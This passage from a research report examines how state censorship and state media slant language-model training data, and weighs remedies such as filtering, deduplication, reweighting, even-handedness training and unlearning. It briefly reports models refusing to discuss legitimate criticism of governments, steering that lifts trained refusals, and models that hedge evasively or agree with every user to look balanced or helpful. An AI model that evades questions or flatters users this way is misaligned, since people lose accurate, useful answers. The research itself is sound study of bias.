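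The rise in official-narrative answers doesn't show how the narrative entered the models. Yang and colleagues think changes in post-training are a likely cause, and Alibaba could have replaced refusals with approved answers. But a developer who only trained a model to refuse less would also get more official-narrative answers if the model had already learned that slant from the corpus. These answers were much more common when the researchers named a subject in text (36.5%) than when they showed a picture of it (9.8%). This suggests that the slant comes mainly from text the models learned from, in pretraining or afterwards.

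In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) likewise call refusal rates an incomplete measure, because Chinese models refused some criticism of the government even though they could distinguish it from attempts to organise protests.

### How far to trust the judges

Identifying an official-narrative answer takes more judgment than identifying a refusal, and model judges make different errors in different studies. Frank had a person and several models classify the 96 answers from his experiment on three models. The person labelled 16% of the answers evasive, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 32%, and Google's Gemini 45%. Most of the disagreements were about incomplete answers, which the model judges tended to treat as political evasion. Gemini also produced the official-narrative scores for the Qwen models, so those scores may be too high.

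In Yang and colleagues' study, the two model judges made the opposite error: they missed more than half of the official-narrative answers that a majority of three experts had identified among 200 responses. When a judge did flag an answer, the experts usually agreed. The experts agreed with each other almost completely on refusals but much less on official-narrative answers, scoring 0.97 and 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

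The two studies used different material and instructions, so a correction for one judge's errors can't simply be applied to another's. Comparisons between models are safer than absolute rates, provided the judge makes similar errors on each model. Its errors may differ between model generations if newer models write longer and more carefully hedged answers.

### Facts and balance that the corpus did not supply

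Lifting a refusal gives access only to what the model has learned. García-Ferrero and colleagues acknowledge that steering could not produce a balanced answer if the training text left a subject out or presented only one view of it. They think this will be rare, because it is very hard to remove a subject completely from such large collections of text, and Qwen had evidently learned a lot about the subjects it refused to discuss.

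That argument is strongest for the subjects these studies used. Journalists and historians abroad have written about Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang for decades, so a Chinese model can learn about them from English text. A strike in a small city may have appeared only in Chinese social media posts that censors deleted within a day. None of these studies tested how much models had learned about such events.

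If newspapers had filled the corpus with the official account of the fictional dam collapse, which blamed the rain, the model would usually still repeat that account after someone removed its trained refusal to discuss the collapse. If censors had deleted every mention of the inspector, the model could mention one only by making him up, and a reader could not tell the invention from a recovered fact.

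Researchers could look for this limit by choosing events covered by anywhere from thousands of surviving uncensored documents to none. They would then apply the same honesty training and check the answers against records the developer could not have used. If the model recovered a smaller share of the facts as surviving text became scarcer, but still answered general questions about the same places, missing text would explain the gaps better than hidden knowledge would. Researchers would need to know what the model was trained on, which the developers of the censored models in these studies have not published.

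## Reducing a slant learned from the corpus

A developer who wants to reduce a slant can change the corpus before training, train the finished model further, or change how the model handles a question. Some of these remedies only remove text that a government added, so they can't restore what censors deleted. Most of the evidence on how well these remedies work comes from studies of other kinds of bias.

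### Dropping state outlets

The simplest filter is a list of web addresses whose pages the developer drops before pretraining. Its effect depends on the language. In Uyghur, state media supply 17.8% of the pages that Li and colleagues counted, and 58.5% of those come from controlled outlets, so the filter would remove

0.178 × 0.585 ≈ 10.4%

of all Uyghur pages, or about 17,000 out of 166,000. The same calculation gives 6.7% for Serbian in the Latin script and 4.3% for Tibetan. The rest of the Uyghur state media pages come from outlets that have no label, so the developer would have to decide about those separately. A language with so little text also can't easily spare a tenth of it.

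Filtering out known government and news sites by web address would miss most of the copied text in Chinese. About 88% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated media come from other sites, so some 2.7 million of the 3.1 million would remain. The filter would also discard roughly 3 million pages from government and court sites, most of which share little wording with the state texts, so a model would lose much of what it could learn about Chinese law and administration.

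Filtering can also make a model less capable. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl pages with models trained on filtered versions. With enough training, a model with a billion parameters predicted text best after learning from the unfiltered pages, while a model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filtered sets. This suggests that large models tolerate low-quality text, but the filters didn't target political text, so the result doesn't show that propaganda has no effect on them.

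### Matching, deduplicating and reweighting

A developer could search for official wording instead of official web addresses. Waight and colleagues' five-word test would find all 3.1 million matched documents. Dropping them would remove up to 24% of the pages on some political subjects, including pages that quote a speech to criticise it. It would also miss paraphrases.

Cutting only the copied passages would remove less text than dropping whole pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested filtering single tokens to keep models from learning dangerous skills. It suggests the results probably extend to a model's character, but does not test this.

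One of Waight and colleagues' training runs gives a rough idea of what a text filter would achieve. The copy of Llama 2 trained on filtered Chinese web pages still became more favourable to China, though less so than the copy trained on scripted news. The researchers did not train a copy on the same pages unfiltered, so the filter's own effect is unknown.

Removing duplicates reduces the advantage a government gains from repetition. When Li and colleagues kept only the latest copy of each web address, their English state media pages fell by nearly three quarters, but their pages in other languages fell only from 39 million to 37 million. The pages came from FineWeb, whose developers found that models performed worse when they removed duplicates across the whole collection. Keeping one copy per address also removes repeated BBC articles as readily as repeated RT articles. If 160 newspapers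 print the same script, all 160 copies remain because each has its own address.

Comparing the text itself catches more of these copies, but the menus and advertisements around an article can hide the match. CulturaX was already deduplicated when Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million matches in it.

Reweighting keeps every document but changes how often the model trains on it. The table uses the fictional dam example again, starting with 20 documents that blame the rain and 20 that blame the ignored warning. It shows the share of the text that blames the rain after the government adds 160 copies of one script, after censors delete 18 of the documents about the warning, and after they delete all 20.

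| Remedy | 160 copies added | 18 documents deleted | All 20 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% | 100% |
| Keep one copy of the script | 51% | 91% | 100% |
| Count each document about the warning ten times | 47% | 50% | 100% |
| Add 20 new documents about the warning | 82% | 48% | 50% |

Removing duplicates almost completely reverses the effect of a state flooding the corpus with repeated text, but it does not restore what censors have deleted. Reweighting can compensate for deletion if some of the targeted documents survive, but a model that trains on those documents ten times also trains ten times on any mistakes in them. If censors have deleted all of them, only adding new text helps.

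Reweighting also requires a target share for each explanation. In this example the government did ignore a warning, so a model that gives both explanations equal weight is still misleading, even though a 50% share looks balanced.

### Restoring missing text

Missing text is harder to correct for than repeated text. A developer can find a repeated script by counting its copies, but has to learn from a source outside the corpus what is missing. Translated foreign reporting, licensed newspaper archives and posts that researchers saved before censors deleted them could all fill gaps.

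*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI affects a model's own behaviour, offers some evidence that adding text works better than removing it. Once the researchers had added synthetic documents that portrayed AI positively, also filtering out existing discussions of AI brought only marginal gains. Those gains largely disappeared after post-training, and the researchers concluded that they didn't justify the effort or the risk of losing useful text.

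This approach applies only partly to censorship. A developer can invent stories about well-behaved AI, but inventing reports of a strike that censors erased from the record would be fabrication.

Publishers' opt-outs make the shortage worse. Between one crawl in late 2023 and the next in early 2024, the controlled share of English state media pages rose from 69.8% to 80.9%. Developers who respect publishers' wishes can't easily reverse this. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company's crawler follows robots.txt instructions and doesn't open pages that require a login.

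If independent public broadcasters had as many pages in the latest crawl as they had in 2013, the controlled share would be about 43% instead of 93%, even with every state page kept. Developers could recover some of that text by paying to license it. But they have more reason to pay a large English-language newspaper than a small exile outlet that publishes in Uyghur or Turkmen, and the gaps are probably worse in those languages.

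### Whether changes to the corpus last

Cleaning a corpus is worthwhile only if the benefit survives later training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two 2025 studies of safety training which found that behaviour learned in pretraining is hard to remove in post-training. If the same is true of political slant, developers should deal with it early. In *Alignment Pretraining*, however, post-training removed most of the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models.

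*Helpfulness Hurts* found that helpfulness training conducted only in English reduced compassion for animals in other languages too. The average compassion score in those languages fell from 38.6% to 22.9%, and the score in Vietnamese fell from 60.0% to 17.8%. Training on programming, also in English, raised the average to 48.6%.

English post-training might therefore weaken a political slant in Chinese even if developers don't intend it to. But Waight and colleagues' Llama models kept their slant in Chinese after instruction training in English, and the slant shrank when the training was in Chinese. That experiment is closer to the political case, so a developer would be unwise to rely on English training alone.

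Filtering also stops working once someone trains the model on the removed text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested this with models that learn from protein sequences. Filtering made a model worse at predicting laboratory results for viral proteins. Ordinary further training recovered part of the lost performance, and training on the removed data recovered all of it. Proteins are a distant comparison for politics, but a company that downloads a filtered model could presumably restore a slant by training it on state news.

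### Training for even-handedness

Developers can also leave the corpus unchanged and train the model to treat political positions equally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding Claude for answers that fit a set of written traits. One trait is that nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Anthropic has used such traits since early 2024, and in its own app it also gives Claude instructions on even-handedness before each conversation.

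To measure the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, pairing requests from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model's two answers were similar in depth, engagement and evidence. It rated the answers similar in 97% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% for itself, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. When GPT-5 judged a sample, its ratings matched Sonnet's 92% of the time. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5.

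These scores are weak evidence about state influence. Anthropic acknowledges that the test mainly covers American politics and did not assess other countries' politics. It also gives no separate results by language.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has similar limits. It describes a test that leaves out web search and uses about 500 questions in American English, on 100 topics drawn from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural disputes. OpenAI reports that the main types of bias were consistent across regions and takes this as a sign that the method works globally. But a model could show the same types of bias everywhere and still favour one government much more than another.

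Waight and colleagues' 2026 audit found that models from both companies still gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, so training for even-handedness had not closed the gap. Outsiders can't tell whether the gap would have been wider without that training.

A fairly small amount of training can make a large difference to a model's left–right slant. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. They tested it on matched pairs of subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and scored how evenly it framed the two sides and how helpful its answers were.

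The researchers scored both balance and helpfulness because a model can do well on either one with bad answers. It can look balanced by hedging until its answers are useless, or look helpful by agreeing with every user. On prompts about framing, the researchers multiplied a reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness, so an evasive answer earned little however balanced it was. The balance score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and the helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers during training and GPT-5.5 scored the final test, so the model hadn't simply been trained to score well with the judge that tested it.

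A developer could adapt this method by pairing governments instead of parties, or by pairing the same question in Chinese and English. But a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, for example by making its English answers as favourable as its Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a fairly small gap between languages for much the same reason. Training that rewards balance also can't teach a model facts missing from its corpus, such as an inspector's warning.

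### Answering through another language

A company could translate every question into English, have the model answer in English and translate the answer back. A user in China might then get facts that censors had removed from Chinese pages. Waight and colleagues object that this would remove "just a visible symptom". The state text would still be in the training data, and it has some influence on English answers too. Researchers would also lose the comparison between languages that revealed the slant.

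Translating questions into English may still be worthwhile if it gives users more accurate answers, even though the model's training hasn't changed. But the English answer isn't always better. In Bladon's test of disputes between countries, the post-trained Qwen 2.5 scored +2.91 in favour of China in English, +1.92 in Chinese and about +0.89 in French. Translating Chinese questions into English would have made this model's answers more favourable to China.

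If a company sent every question through one language, all its users would get that language's slant, and no language is obviously neutral. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* found that answers about the war in Ukraine differed by language, and that these differences resembled wider political divisions, including countries' votes at the United Nations and their aid to Ukraine.

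It could also lose local knowledge. A parent who asked in Icelandic when to vaccinate a child, for example, might get the American schedule.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training text from a finished model without training it again from scratch. The most common method, gradient ascent, is ordinary training in reverse. It adjusts the model to make the chosen text less probable, and many versions add a penalty for changing anything else. In simplified form, the model minimises

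−*L* + *λD*,

where *L* is its prediction error on the text to forget, *D* is how much its predictions on other text have changed, and *λ* sets how heavily those changes count.

*SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025), a review of these methods, distinguishes removing knowledge from only suppressing its effect on a model's behaviour. Suppression is less secure. For example, some refusals that Perplexity had trained out of DeepSeek-R1 returned in a compressed version of the model.

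Political slant is hard to remove by unlearning. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) argues that general methods can't reduce many social biases at once while preserving a model's knowledge and abilities. State news also mixes slant with ordinary facts. If a model unlearned a scripted report on an interest rate cut, it might forget the new rates as well as the praise for the government.

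The method also lowers the probability of one answer without specifying a replacement. If a developer makes the rain explanation less probable, that probability shifts to other answers. A model that had learned about the ignored warning might then mention it, but one that hadn't might make up another cause, such as an earthquake.

### Who decides what counts as state-shaped

Apart from removing duplicates, all the changes to the corpus require someone to judge which text is state-shaped or what is missing. The judgment is contentious even with a clear rule. Suppose a developer drops every outlet that Li and colleagues label as controlled. In English, this would remove the following numbers of pages:

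| Country of outlet | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| United States | 9.2 million |
| Russia | 8.3 million |
| Singapore | 4.6 million |
| South Africa | 3.8 million |
| Qatar | 3.6 million |
| China | 2.4 million |

The American pages come mostly from Voice of America and related broadcasters, and the Qatari ones from outlets such as Al Jazeera. The filter would also remove 98% of the English-language pages from Ukrainian state media, including pages from the national news agency, but keep the BBC and other public broadcasters listed as independent in the database.

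A developer could solve part of this problem by using the label that applied when a page was published, which would keep a 2015 Voice of America report in the corpus. Li and colleagues plan to obtain the full history of the labels for this purpose.

A developer could instead exclude only certain countries' outlets, as Tilde did when it removed Russian sites under EU sanctions. Critics could object that this replaces one government's influence with another's, and that post-training similarly replaces it with a company's. In Bladon's test, post-training moved all three Western models against China, but we can't tell from the score alone whether this corrected a slant or introduced one.

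Supporters of filtering can reply that an unfiltered corpus isn't neutral either, because it keeps the effects of censors' deletions and publishers' opt-outs. The objection is also weaker against adding suppressed facts than against adjusting a model's tone, because adding facts requires less political judgment. Anyone can check a claim about the inspector's warning against the inspector's letter, but no document can establish how warmly a model should describe a government.

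Ceron and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't aim for equal balance, because real political neutrality is impossible and giving every opinion an equal chance could conflict with constitutions or human rights. They want developers to document what their training data contains, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its source. Commercial developers currently reveal little. Anthropic's system card, for example, describes its training data only in general terms, as a proprietary mix of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by models. If companies published a list of the outlets they exclude, with a reason and a date for each, outsiders could at least challenge particular decisions.
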